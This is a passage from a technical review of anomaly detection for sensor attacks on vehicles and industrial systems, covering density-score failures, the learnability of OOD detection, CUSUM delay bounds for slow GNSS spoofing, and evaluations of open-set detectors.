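Detectors often fall well short of the ceiling, because they reduce several measurements to one number. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that for practically any such score, even one based on perfect knowledge of $P$, there are other distributions that it detects no better than chance. ("Out-of-distribution" data are data from a different distribution than the training data.)

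One of their examples applies directly to the chi-square test. For two independent residuals with a standard deviation of 1, the test's score is $r_1^2 + r_2^2$, the squared distance from zero. Suppose an attack makes the two residuals always have the same sign but doesn't change their sizes. The scores then have the same distribution as without an attack, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The attack is still detectable in principle, because residuals share a sign only half the time when there is no attack. The total variation distance is therefore 0.5, and the ceiling on the detection rate at 1% false alarms is 51%.

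In a more extreme version, the attack makes the two residuals exactly equal while leaving their combined distance from zero unchanged. An alarm for equal residuals would catch every attacked reading and, with precise enough sensors, almost never go off in normal flight. The chi-square test still does no better than chance. Someone who thought of this attack could easily add the alarm, but nothing in normal data favors it over countless other checks.

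Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of normal data. The table compares three of these regions for a single reading that follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A detector that flags everything outside its region has a false-alarm rate of 5% in all three cases.

| Readings accepted as normal | Detection rate, shift of +3 | Detection rate, shift of −3 | Detection rate, frozen at 0 |
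|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1.96 and 1.96 | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| Below 1.64 | 91% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| All except −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 100% |

Only the last of the three detectors catches a frozen sensor, although rejecting the most common values seems absurd. Choosing a region therefore means guessing what attacks look like.

The most common method raises an alarm wherever the normal density $p(x)$ is low. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) identify the assumption behind it. The best score is $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q$ is the density of attacked readings. This ranks readings in the same order as $1/p(x)$ only if $q$ is constant, meaning that attacked readings are spread evenly over the range of normal ones. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a low-density alarm can perform arbitrarily badly when they are not. Tuning on evenly scattered artificial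 outliers relies on much the same assumption.

### Density depends on the units

Even the meaning of "low density" depends on how the builder writes down the measurements. If an invertible function $f$ converts a reading $x$ into new units, the density becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

When a function $f$ converts readings to new units, their density falls where $f$ spreads them apart and rises where it pushes them together. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the conversion should not affect which readings count as anomalies, at least for a detector with unlimited data, because the readings contain the same information in either unit.

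A car's speed shows how badly density can violate this principle. Suppose that normal speeds $v$ range from 10 to 30 metres per second with density $1/(v \ln 3)$, so slow speeds are the most common. The car could equally record the time it takes to travel one metre, $1/v$. The formula then gives a density of $v/\ln 3$, which is highest at the fastest speeds. Two builders who know these densities perfectly and allow 5% false alarms get opposite detectors:

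- The one who uses speed rejects anything above 28.4 metres per second.
- The one who uses time per metre rejects anything below 10.6 metres per second.

A builder who uses the logarithm of speed gets a constant density, so no normal speed scores as more suspicious than any other.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that units can produce any ranking at all. Take any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, and define new units by

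$$f(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

The slope of $f$ is $p(x)/s(x)$, so the density in the new units is $p(x)$ divided by that slope, which is $s(x)$. With several measurements, changing the units of one is enough. They also prove that with two or more measurements, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal reading and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting all the data to a standard bell curve first, as some neural networks are trained to do, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

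Zhang and colleagues object that no change of units can give a positive density to a reading that never occurs in normal operation. A speed of 50 metres per second has a density of zero in all three versions of the car example. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes every density positive everywhere, so it is risky to assume that anomalies lie wholly outside the normal range. For vehicles, the objection holds for physically impossible readings, which a simple range check would also catch. It does not apply to a false speed of 29 metres per second, which one of the two detectors rejects and the other accepts.

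Dividing the normal density by a second, "background" density removes the dependence on units, because the slope of $f$ cancels. The builder must then choose the background density, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. They prefer this to a low-density alarm, where the choice of units implies such a guess without anyone noticing.

### Foreign data that score as more normal than the training data

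Before these proofs, an experiment cast doubt on density scores. Deep generative models are neural networks that learn to produce new examples like their training data, and many also assign a density to any input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New animal and vehicle photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image.

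The same thing happened with a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. A model trained on house numbers gave the animal and vehicle photographs a lower density, so the failure did not occur in reverse. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is particularly associated with foreign data that are "simpler" than the training data.

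An attack that makes sensor data simpler can also make it score as more normal than genuine data. For example, the sum of squares of 100 independent residuals, each with a standard deviation of 1, averages 100. If an attack replaces them with residuals half as noisy, the average falls to 25. Density rises as this sum falls, so the attacked readings almost always score as more normal than genuine ones. A chi-square test with only an upper threshold would practically never raise an alarm.

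Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed raising an alarm when the density is either unusually high or unusually low. This method detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. It also works in the calculation above, where the normal sum has a standard deviation of about 14, so a value of 25 is more than five standard deviations below average. But because the score is still based on density alone, it misses the attack that gives two residuals the same sign, and it depends on the units just as much.

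Zhang and colleagues instead attribute this to errors in the trained models' probabilities for images they hardly ever generate. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 100 foreign ones. If a model shifts just over 0.01% of its probability from the normal images evenly onto the foreign ones, each foreign image becomes more likely than any normal one. The model still generates normal images more than 99.9% of the time, and its average score on normal data hardly changes, so a builder who tests it only on normal data would barely notice the error.

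This explanation assumes that house numbers never occur among the animal and vehicle photographs. The assumption is reasonable for those images but fits noisy sensor readings less well. In the example with 100 residuals, the score fails even though the density is exactly right, because quiet readings are possible in normal operation but very rare.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn how neighbouring pixels are related rather than what is specific to the training images. These relationships are much the same in many kinds of image. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can give a high density to images unlike its training data but never generate them. The probability of a region is roughly its density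 multiplied by its volume, and simple images vary in so few directions that the volume around them is tiny.

Their remedy estimates an image's *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which the model allows the image to vary, and accepts the image only if both this number and the density are high. It matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same kinds of model, including diffusion models. It fixes a specific failure on images simpler than the training data. A frozen or overly smooth sensor signal might be a comparable case, but the experiments did not use vehicle data.

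### Extra features hide an attack

A builder who cannot predict which measurement an attack will disturb may include every measurement. Each new feature can raise the best achievable detection rate, but it also adds normal variation to the score. Suppose an attack shifts one feature by four standard deviations, and the detector applies a chi-square test with a 1% false alarm rate to that feature and a number of independent, undisturbed ones.

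| Features in the test | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 92% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 58% |
| 50 | 76.2 | About 20% |

The attack adds an average of 16 to the score in every row. With 50 features, however, the normal score has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so an extra 16 is not unusual. The attacked feature is still in the data and the total variation distance is still 0.95, so the attack becomes hard to detect only when the detector adds the features together.

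Separate tests, which did better on the eight residuals earlier, would catch about 61% here at the same overall false-alarm rate. If the attack spread a shift of the same total size evenly over all 50 features, separate tests would catch about 4%, while the chi-square test would still catch 20%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured this kind of dilution in four image classifiers. They scored images by Mahalanobis distance, which weights and combines features as the chi-square test does. Keeping only the combinations of features most useful for detecting a particular set of foreign images raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Finding those combinations required the foreign images, and the combinations that worked best for one set made detection worse on others.

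Removing features or compressing them with PCA can discard the evidence of an attack. A neural network can also miss an attack if it never learns the features that would reveal it. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely above guessing, because the network had not learned the features that separate dogs from cats.

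### When a detector can learn to catch unknown classes

These examples don't show whether enough normal data could eventually solve the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) define when detection is *learnable*. They consider a set of situations, each pairing a normal distribution with a foreign one, and a class of detectors the builder can choose from. Detection is learnable if some training method, given only normal data, gets closer and closer to the performance of the best detector in the class as the data grow. It must do so at a rate that holds in every situation in the set.

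If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any class of detectors that offers a real choice, because normal and false readings can overlap. When a reading could be either, accepting it risks missing an attack and rejecting it risks a false alarm. The better decision depends on how often each case occurs, which cannot be determined from normal data alone.

Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

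1. The class has limited flexibility, in the sense that there is a largest number of readings that its detectors can divide into normal and abnormal in every possible way. (This number is the VC dimension.)
2. For every reading, some detector in the class rejects it.
3. Some detectors in the class accept infinitely many readings, or there is no limit on how many they accept.

Standard neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when readings can take any value. In ordinary classification, limited flexibility makes learning possible because examples of both classes determine where the boundary should go. Here the foreign class can lie anywhere outside the normal data, and a model with limited flexibility can't fit every boundary this might require.

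Fang and colleagues prove when detection is learnable for one normal class, a finite number of possible readings, and no overlap between normal and attack readings. Suppose the available detectors include one that accepts everything and, for any given reading, one that rejects it. Detection is then learnable if and only if the available detectors cover practically every way of dividing the readings into accepted and rejected. With that many detectors available, the builder can memorize the normal readings and reject everything else. Digital sensors have a finite number of readings, but ten 16-bit sensors have $2^{160}$ combinations, about $10^{48}$, so no vehicle could collect enough data to do this in general.

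Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful results by adding assumptions about the data. They also relax the definition of learnability to let the amount of data needed differ between situations. The table gives their results for measurements that can take any value.

| Assumption about normal and foreign readings | Learnable? |
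|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No |
| A gap of more than a known distance $\tau$ separates them | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the normal readings have a density and fill a region without dents or holes | Yes, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every case |

A fixed amount of data is enough if the normal readings stay within a region of known size and there is either a gap or a smooth density.

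In the case with a gap, a simple detector accepts any reading within $\tau$ of a training reading and rejects the rest. It cannot miss a foreign reading, because none comes within $\tau$ of a normal one. Its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill in the normal region, but this can take an enormous amount of data. If ten measurements each ranged over ten times $\tau$ and every combination were normal, covering them all would take at least four billion readings. Physical links between measurements greatly reduce this number, since a drone's gyroscope and compass, for example, do not vary independently.

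Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have such favourable properties. For example, a gap may well separate images of different kinds of object. Sensor attacks are harder to detect because an attacker can choose false values within the normal range. There is then no gap unless the detector also receives other data that contradict those values.

Blanchard and colleagues avoid assumptions about the attack's shape by using a second set of data. Alongside known normal readings, the builder has unlabelled ones, a share $\pi$ of which come from attacks. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of normal and attacked readings, the unlabelled data have density $(1-\pi)p + \pi q$. Dividing by $p$ gives

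$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,p(x) + \pi\, q(x)}{p(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

For any $\pi$ above zero, the left side ranks readings in the same order as $q(x)/p(x)$, the best possible score. The builder can therefore train an ordinary classifier to separate known normal data from unlabelled data and, with enough of both, get the best detector for the attacks in the unlabelled data. This doesn't require labelling attacks or knowing how common they are. The method can also find attacks that produce common readings, because they make those readings more frequent than in the normal data.

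However, the normal readings in both sets must have the same distribution. If the unlabelled flights were windier, the classifier would learn to detect wind. Rare attacks are also a problem, because the bound on the detector's excess missed attacks is proportional to $1/\pi$. In the earlier fleet, where one window in 120,000 was under attack, this factor multiplies the bound by 120,000.

If the unlabelled data contain no attacks, they provide no information about $q$. For this case, Blanchard and colleagues assume that attacks are spread evenly and mix in a small share of artificial readings to represent them. Real attacks, if there were any, would outweigh these readings. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no statistical test can put a useful upper limit on the share of attacks in the unlabelled data, however many readings the builder collects. An attack that does appear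 in those data is no longer unseen, so the guarantee does not extend to a different attack that appears later.

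## Attacks that build up slowly within normal variation

A false satellite position that drifts by a few centimetres per reading can take a vehicle many metres off course without breaking any of the limits that would immediately catch a 100-kilometre jump. The vehicle's state estimator gradually incorporates the error into its position estimate, and its controller then steers the vehicle using that estimate.

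Suppose that a drone is hovering over a fixed point. It gets five satellite fixes a second, its Kalman filter has a gain of 0.2, and its normal residuals have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Its reported position then starts to drift east by 10 centimetres per fix. The filter adds a fifth of each residual to its estimate, so the residual stops growing once a fifth of it equals the drift per fix:

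$$0.2\,r = 0.1 \text{ m}, \qquad r = 0.5 \text{ m}$$

The residual then stays at half a standard deviation, however far the false position moves. A filter that also estimates velocity can remove even this residual, because it can treat the drift as real motion unless another instrument measures the velocity.

The controller acts on the estimate, not on the true position. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, derive the effect for a linear vehicle. With noise left out and a target of zero, it is

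$$x(k+1) = (A + BG)\,x(k) - BG\,e(k)$$

where $G$ is the controller's gain and $e$ is the true state minus the estimated one. The error $e$ moves the vehicle just as an extra command would. As the hovering drone's estimate drifts east, the controller flies west to correct it, and the drone leaves its point at half a metre per second.

### How long detection takes

A detector can add up evidence over many readings, as the CUSUM does, and so escape the ceiling that applies to a single reading. This takes time. Let $P$ be the distribution of normal readings, $Q$ the distribution under attack, and $N$ the average number of readings between false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the classical lower bound on the average delay, which for large $N$ is roughly

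$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln N}{KL(Q \,\|\, P)}, \qquad KL(Q \,\|\, P) = \int q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* $KL$ is the average evidence that one attacked reading provides, and $\ln N$ is roughly the total evidence needed before an alarm. For independent Gaussian residuals with a bias of $\delta$ standard deviations, the divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so halving the bias quadruples the detection delay.

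With 10,000 readings between false alarms, $\ln N$ is 9.2. A bias of 0.5 standard deviations then takes about 74 readings to detect, or 15 seconds at five readings a second. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,840 readings, or 6 minutes.

The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. With an average of 10,000 readings between false alarms, a more precise approximation puts the best CUSUM's detection delay at about 49 readings (10 seconds) for the larger bias and 605 readings (2 minutes) for the smaller. The drone in the example would move about 5 metres before an alarm with the larger bias and about 12 metres with the smaller, because the smaller bias goes undetected for so much longer.

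These delays also assume that the builder tuned the CUSUM to the bias that occurs. The table shows the effect of tuning it to a different bias. Each detector averages 10,000 readings between false alarms and tests for a bias in one known direction.

| CUSUM tuned for a bias of | Delay at a bias of 1 | Delay at 0.5 | Delay at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 73 | About 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 49 | About 1,500 |
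| 0.1 | 42 | 87 | About 605 |

A builder who has never seen the attack has to guess which column of the table will apply. A detector tuned for the smallest bias needs at most 38 more readings in this table, and it saves over 2,000 if the attack turns out to be slow. But it is also more sensitive to small errors in the vehicle model. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that any fixed shift in the average can be detected with a delay that grows only with the logarithm of $N$, though the constants get worse as the shift approaches zero.

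Variation in normal operation lengthens the delay further. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) extends the bound to a class of distributions that all count as normal, using the divergence from the attacked data to the closest member of the class. If different payloads can shift the drone's average residual by up to 0.4 standard deviations, an attack that brings the average to 0.5 is only 0.1 away from a normal value, and the formula gives a delay of 1,840 readings instead of 74.

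For a fixed bias, making false alarms 100 times rarer adds relatively little delay, raising the best delay at a bias of 0.5 from 49 readings to about 86. But *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that the delay can grow in proportion to $N$ if the attacker knows the detector's false-alarm setting and weakens the attack to suit it. At a bias of 0.01 standard deviations, for example, even the best CUSUM takes about 5,600 readings on average to detect the attack, more than half the 10,000 it would take to raise a false alarm with no attack.

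The damage from such a weak attack depends on how harm grows with the bias. Ramtin and colleagues define total damage as the detection delay multiplied by the harm per reading. A bias of 0.1 does more than twice as much total damage as a bias of 0.5 if harm is proportional to the bias, as with the drifting drone, but about half as much if harm grows with the square of the bias.

### Measuring harm instead of detections

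*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed judging detectors by how much harm an attacker can do without being detected. The team had built a detector for a room-sized water-treatment plant, and it caught every attack they first tried. They did not consider this good evidence, because it is easy to invent attacks that a detector will catch. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Detection rate cannot be used to compare detectors against such an attacker, because it is 0% for all of them.

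Their measure has two parts:

- how far an undetected attack can push a chosen quantity, such as a vehicle's position, per unit of time
- the average time between false alarms in normal operation

A detector is better if it allows less harm for the same time between false alarms.

For a simple detector, part of the answer follows from the alarm rule. A test on single residuals with 10,000 readings between false alarms has a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations, so the average residual in an undetected attack could be nearly that large. A CUSUM with an allowance of $b$ and a threshold of $\tau$ limits the average over $n$ readings without an alarm:

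$$\text{average residual} \le b + \frac{\tau}{n}$$

With $b = 0.5$, keeping the same time between false alarms requires a $\tau$ of about 8, so the average over 100 readings cannot exceed 0.58 without raising an alarm. In the drone example, a lasting residual of 1 metre corresponds to a drift of 1 metre per second. The single-reading test can therefore miss a drift of up to 3.9 metres per second, and the CUSUM one of up to about 0.6.

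Urbina and colleagues found a similar difference in a tank at their plant, which overflowed if the real water level rose 0.3 metres above the reported one. They tried 20 undetected attacks that averaged 40 minutes each. With single-reading tests, the tank overflowed unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. A CUSUM prevented overflows with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, but that average is based on eight hours of normal operation and so on only about three false alarms.

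A more detailed model of the process also slowed the harm. In another part of the plant, an undetected attack could make the water dangerously acidic in less than three minutes under two of the models, but needed more than five minutes under the most detailed one. No model prevented it indefinitely. A drone's state changes much faster than a water tank's, but the time an undetected attack needs to cause harm can be measured for vehicles too.

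The harm measure has clear advantages over F1 for unseen attacks. It covers every undetected attack on the chosen sensors, including those nobody has described, while F1 describes performance only on the attacks in the test data, which may be nothing like a new one. F1 also counts a missed reading at the harmless start of a drift as heavily as one just before a crash.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, reported an attack that displaced a simulated lane-keeping car by 1.25 metres while alarm rates stayed below 2.4%, against 66% to 100% for conventional attacks. An F1 score based on the conventional attacks alone would have made the same detectors look reliable.

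Counting detected attacks instead of flagged readings solves only part of the problem, because a false alarm during an attack also counts as a detection. *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* tested a detector on synthetic data that included slow ramps. The detector flagged only 22.4% of attacked readings but caught every attack at least once, on average within 19 steps. It also flagged 2.3% of normal readings. If false alarms were independent, a detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch about 84% of attacks lasting 80 steps, the shortest in the test. The average delay of 19 steps is better evidence that the detector responds to attacks, since random alarms would take about 43 steps.

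The harm measure also has weaknesses. The builder must choose which sensors an attacker can reach and which harm to measure, so the measure doesn't cover attacks on other sensors. The worst undetected attack is hard to find. Urbina and colleagues searched for it one step at a time, so the true worst case may be worse than the one they found. The measure also needs a model of how the vehicle responds, which is much easier to write for position than for camera images.

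A detector that does well on this measure only slows an attack down. At 0.6 metres per second, the drone would still move 36 metres in a minute. To limit the total distance, the detector needs a position from a source that the attack does not affect. Liu and Papadimitratos, for example, use Wi-Fi and mobile-network positions. The gap between these and the attacked position grows with the drift instead of settling at half a standard deviation.

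### Testing whether residuals look random

Residuals can follow a pattern even when they are all small. Bonczek and colleagues look for two kinds of pattern in a sliding window of each sensor's residuals, without testing the size of the residuals against a limit.

The first test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, checks whether positive and negative residuals balance. It ranks the residuals by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For 100 normal residuals the sum averages 2,525, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the test accepts anything from about 1,955 to 3,095. A bias of half a standard deviation raises the expected sum to about 3,830, far outside that range. A bias of a tenth of a standard deviation raises the expected sum only to about 2,810, so the test would usually miss the bias.

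The second test counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of rising or falling residuals. A hundred random residuals should contain about 66 runs, and the test raises an alarm if there are fewer than 58 or more than 73. It can detect a repeating pattern even when the positive and negative residuals balance.

Bonczek and colleagues simulated attacks on a ground robot's speed sensor. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm, with every test set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

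| Condition | Signed-rank test | Runs test | Single-reading threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Biased residuals with less noise | 99.8% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Repeating pattern | 3.8% | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Each randomness test detected the attack that matched it and missed the other. In an experiment with a real robot, both attacks led it into a restricted area. The alarm rate rose for the matching randomness test but not for the single-reading threshold.

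The comparison is less favourable to randomness tests than it looks, because it used a CUSUM that adds up absolute residuals, as the one in *SAVIOR* does, rather than one with two totals, which responds better to a lasting bias. The worst case also favours the CUSUM. Bonczek and colleagues calculate that in long windows, the signed-rank test allows at most about 29% of residuals to sit at the limit set by a single-reading test. In the drone example, this would cut the possible drift from 3.9 to about 1.1 metres per second, still nearly twice what the CUSUM allows.

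*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a simpler detector, CUSIGN, which does not need to store a window of data. It combines all the residuals into one chi-square score and compares it with the score's normal median. One running total goes up by 1 when the score is above the median and down by 1 when it is below, but never drops below zero. A second total does the reverse. When either total reaches a small threshold, the detector records an alarm and resets that total.

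With a threshold of 2, each total is designed to produce an alarm in one reading out of six. The detector reports an attack only if the alarm rate leaves the range from 9.9% to 23.5%. In a simulation, a persistent attack pushed the rates outside this range but did not change a CUSUM's alarm rate.

However, the simulated attack replaced the noisy residual with a small constant value, so the score was always below its median. CUSIGN probably detected the missing noise rather than the bias. If one of three independent sensors had a bias of half a standard deviation on top of its ordinary noise, the score would exceed its median about 54% of the time instead of 50%. The alarm rate would rise only from 16.7% to about 19%, well within the normal range.

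### Detecting gradual satellite spoofing

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, look for the effects of a drifting position on the drone's mission. Their drone learned by trial and error to reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. Part of its controller, called the critic, estimates how well the flight is likely to go from the current state. In normal flights this estimate gradually rose toward zero as the drone neared its goal, but under spoofing it stayed low.

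The detector keeps a probability for every possible number of steps $l$ since the value's behaviour last changed. When a new value $q$ arrives, it updates them:

$$P(l+1) \propto P(l)\,(1-H)\,p(q \mid l), \qquad P(0) \propto \sum_l P(l)\,H\,p(q \mid l)$$

Here $H$ is the assumed probability of a change at any step, and $p(q \mid l)$ is the probability density of the new value if the last change was $l$ steps ago. If the most probable $l$ drops to a small number, the detector reports spoofing. It needs data from normal flights to set its starting average and spread, but no examples of attacks.

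Over 20 simulated test episodes, the method's accuracy was close to 100%. It beat an autoencoder, limits on signal properties and the Page-Hinkley test, which is related to CUSUM. All the attacks had the same design and completed their shift within 50 time steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the method detects drifts that last for hundreds of steps. Panda and Guo do not report how far the drone had strayed when the alarm came. The method works only on a drone whose controller has a critic, and an attack that made the flight appear to be going well might not lower the critic's value.

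*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* compares a car's movement between satellite fixes with the movement its own sensors measure. It divides the difference by its normal uncertainty, then calculates how fast the difference is changing and how fast that rate is changing. Three small neural networks, one for each of these quantities, process the last ten readings and jointly estimate the probability of spoofing.

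This classifier is supervised because it trained on labelled attacks. On held-out parts of the real driving dataset used for training, it had an F1 of 0.954 and a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. On another recording with two transitions from normal driving to spoofing, it had an F1 of 0.978 and raised an alarm four readings after the first onset and three after the second. Two onsets are too few to establish a typical delay.

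At a new location, partly under trees, the detector missed fewer than 0.1% of attacked windows, but its false-alarm rate rose to 12.6%. The AUC there was 0.9999, so a different threshold would have separated attacked windows from normal ones almost perfectly. A builder could have found a better threshold using only normal driving data from that location.

The ten-reading window limits how slow a drift the detector can catch. If the difference had a bias of 0.1 standard deviations and independent Gaussian noise, even an ideal test on ten readings would flag only about 2% of attacked windows at a 1% false-alarm rate. Windows of 20 or 30 readings did not improve F1, which suggests that the attacks in these data were not that slow.

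## Training with some known attacks to catch others

Most people who build detectors have recordings of at least a few attacks, and leaving them out of training seems wasteful. Training a detector on GPS spoofing should help it catch GPS spoofing, but whether it also helps with false gyroscope readings depends on the detector's design. In some experiments, training on one attack made others harder to detect.

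| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes about a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector combined with a classifier | Normal data and labelled attacks | "Normal", a named attack or "unknown" | It looks unlike normal data, and also unlike the known attacks if the answer is to be "unknown" |
| Training on outliers | Normal data and real or artificial outliers | One anomaly score | The outliers surround normal data on the side where the attack falls |
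| Meta-learning | Several labelled attacks, then a few labelled examples of the new one | "Normal" or "attack" | A small adjustment to what separated the old attacks will separate the new one |

### What a classifier gains and loses

Suppose a vehicle has two independent residuals, one for its satellite position and one for its gyroscope, each with a standard deviation of 1. A known attack raises the position residual by 3. A classifier trained on that attack learns to flag only a high position residual, while a chi-square test flags large residuals of any kind. The table gives both methods' detection rates when the overall false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

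| Detector | Known attack (position +3) | Reversed attack (position −3) | Different sensor (gyroscope +3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Classifier | 75% | Practically 0% | 1% |
| Both, each at 0.5% false alarms | 67% | 46% | 46% |

Running both detectors instead of the chi-square test alone lowers the detection rate by 9 percentage points on new attacks and raises it by 12 on the known one. If all attacks are this strong, the combination detects more attacks overall when more than about 44% of them repeat the known one.

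A new attack can also lie somewhere between these cases. If it shifts the residuals by a total of $m$ standard deviations, at an angle $\theta$ to the known attack, the classifier's detection rate is

$$D = \Phi(m\cos\theta - 2.33)$$

With $m = 3$, the classifier beats the chi-square test only if the angle is below about 35 degrees. In the earlier case with 50 features and $m = 4$, where the chi-square test catches about 20% of attacked readings, the classifier does better up to about 68 degrees. But two random directions among 50 measurements are almost always close to a right angle, so the builder needs a physical reason to expect a new attack to resemble an old one. For example, position drifts to the north and to the north-east are 45 degrees apart, while a position drift and a false rotation are 90 degrees apart.

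### FAST-IDS and the attacks it missed

An *open-set* classifier can label an attack "unknown" instead of having to assign it to one of the classes it learned, as an ordinary classifier must. *FAST-IDS* (Devika S, Hari and colleagues, 2025) places such a classifier behind a novelty detector to check the messages that cars broadcast to one another about their position, speed, acceleration and heading. The data come from a traffic simulation with 19 types of false or disruptive message. These attacks come from other senders and don't target the car's own sensors, but many of them produce similar false values.

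The novelty detector is a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal messages. Devika S and colleagues report an average recall of 92.79%, from 99.67% on normal data and 85.9% on attacks. About 14% of attack data would never reach the classifier. They chose this network from seven versions by comparing recall on both normal and attack data.

The paper trained the second stage on classes 0 to 9 and also tested it on attack types 10 to 19, which were left out of training. The paper numbers its attacks from 1, so class 0 is probably normal driving, which would leave nine attack types for training. The network takes windows of 20 messages, learns to reconstruct the known classes, and labels a window "unknown" when the reconstruction error is too high. On average, it recognized 85% of the unknown attacks.

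| Share recognized as unknown | Attack types |
|---|---|
| 98% to 100% | 10, 14, 15, 18, 19 |
| 81% to 85% | 11, 16, 17 |
| 50% to 55% | 12, 13 |

The two types the network often missed seem to have plausible motion but wrong timing. Type 12 delays messages, so each one gives a position and speed that the car had a little earlier. The network receives no timestamps, so it can't detect the delay. The paper's text doesn't name type 13, but this type has about 12,600 windows of data, compared with about 3,800 for most others, which suggests a flood of messages. Types 14 and 15 have about as many windows as type 13, and the network recognized all of them. They probably falsify the motion values too, while type 13 probably sends plausible values too often. If so, a simple check on when messages arrive might catch what the network missed.

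The 85% average is also probably optimistic. Devika S and colleagues tried thresholds from the 80th to the 93rd percentile of errors on validation data from the known classes, and chose the 91st because it gave the best trade-off between known and unknown classes. The supposedly unknown attacks therefore helped to set the threshold, so this was not a held-out attack test. At the 91st percentile, the system also labels about 9% of known data "unknown". At the 80th, it would catch more new attacks but mislabel about 20% of known data.

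### CITADEL and jamming in a factory

*CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) kept new attacks out of both training and calibration. The system detects radio jamming of wireless sensors in a factory. It uses *channel state information*, the strength and phase of a Wi-Fi signal at each of 52 frequencies. Ordinary receivers already measure this. The known attacks were constant, sweeping and pulsed jamming, each with two waveforms and three power levels.

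The system processes each window of data in four steps:

1. A very small classifier on the sensor decides whether the window is suspicious.
2. A larger classifier labels suspicious windows as normal or as one of the three known kinds of jamming.
3. Three anomaly scores measure how unfamiliar the window is. One rebuilds the window with a generative model and measures how much the classifier's answer changes. The others measure how weakly the classifier responds and how far the window's features lie from those of the nearest known class.
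4. If the average of the three scores is too high, or the change in the classifier's answer is extreme, the system answers "unknown".

Across 15 withheld scenarios, the system labelled an average of 97.1% of windows "unknown", with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Most of the remaining windows still raised an alarm, because the system misclassified them as known jamming.

| Withheld scenario | "Unknown" | Known jamming | Missed |
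|---|---|---|---|
| Constant timing, chirp waveform | 74.8% | 25.2% | 0% |
| Burst timing, triangle waveform | 87.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Pulsed timing, "bruteforce" waveform | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Each of the other 12 | 99.7% to 100% | At most 0.2% | At most 0.1% |

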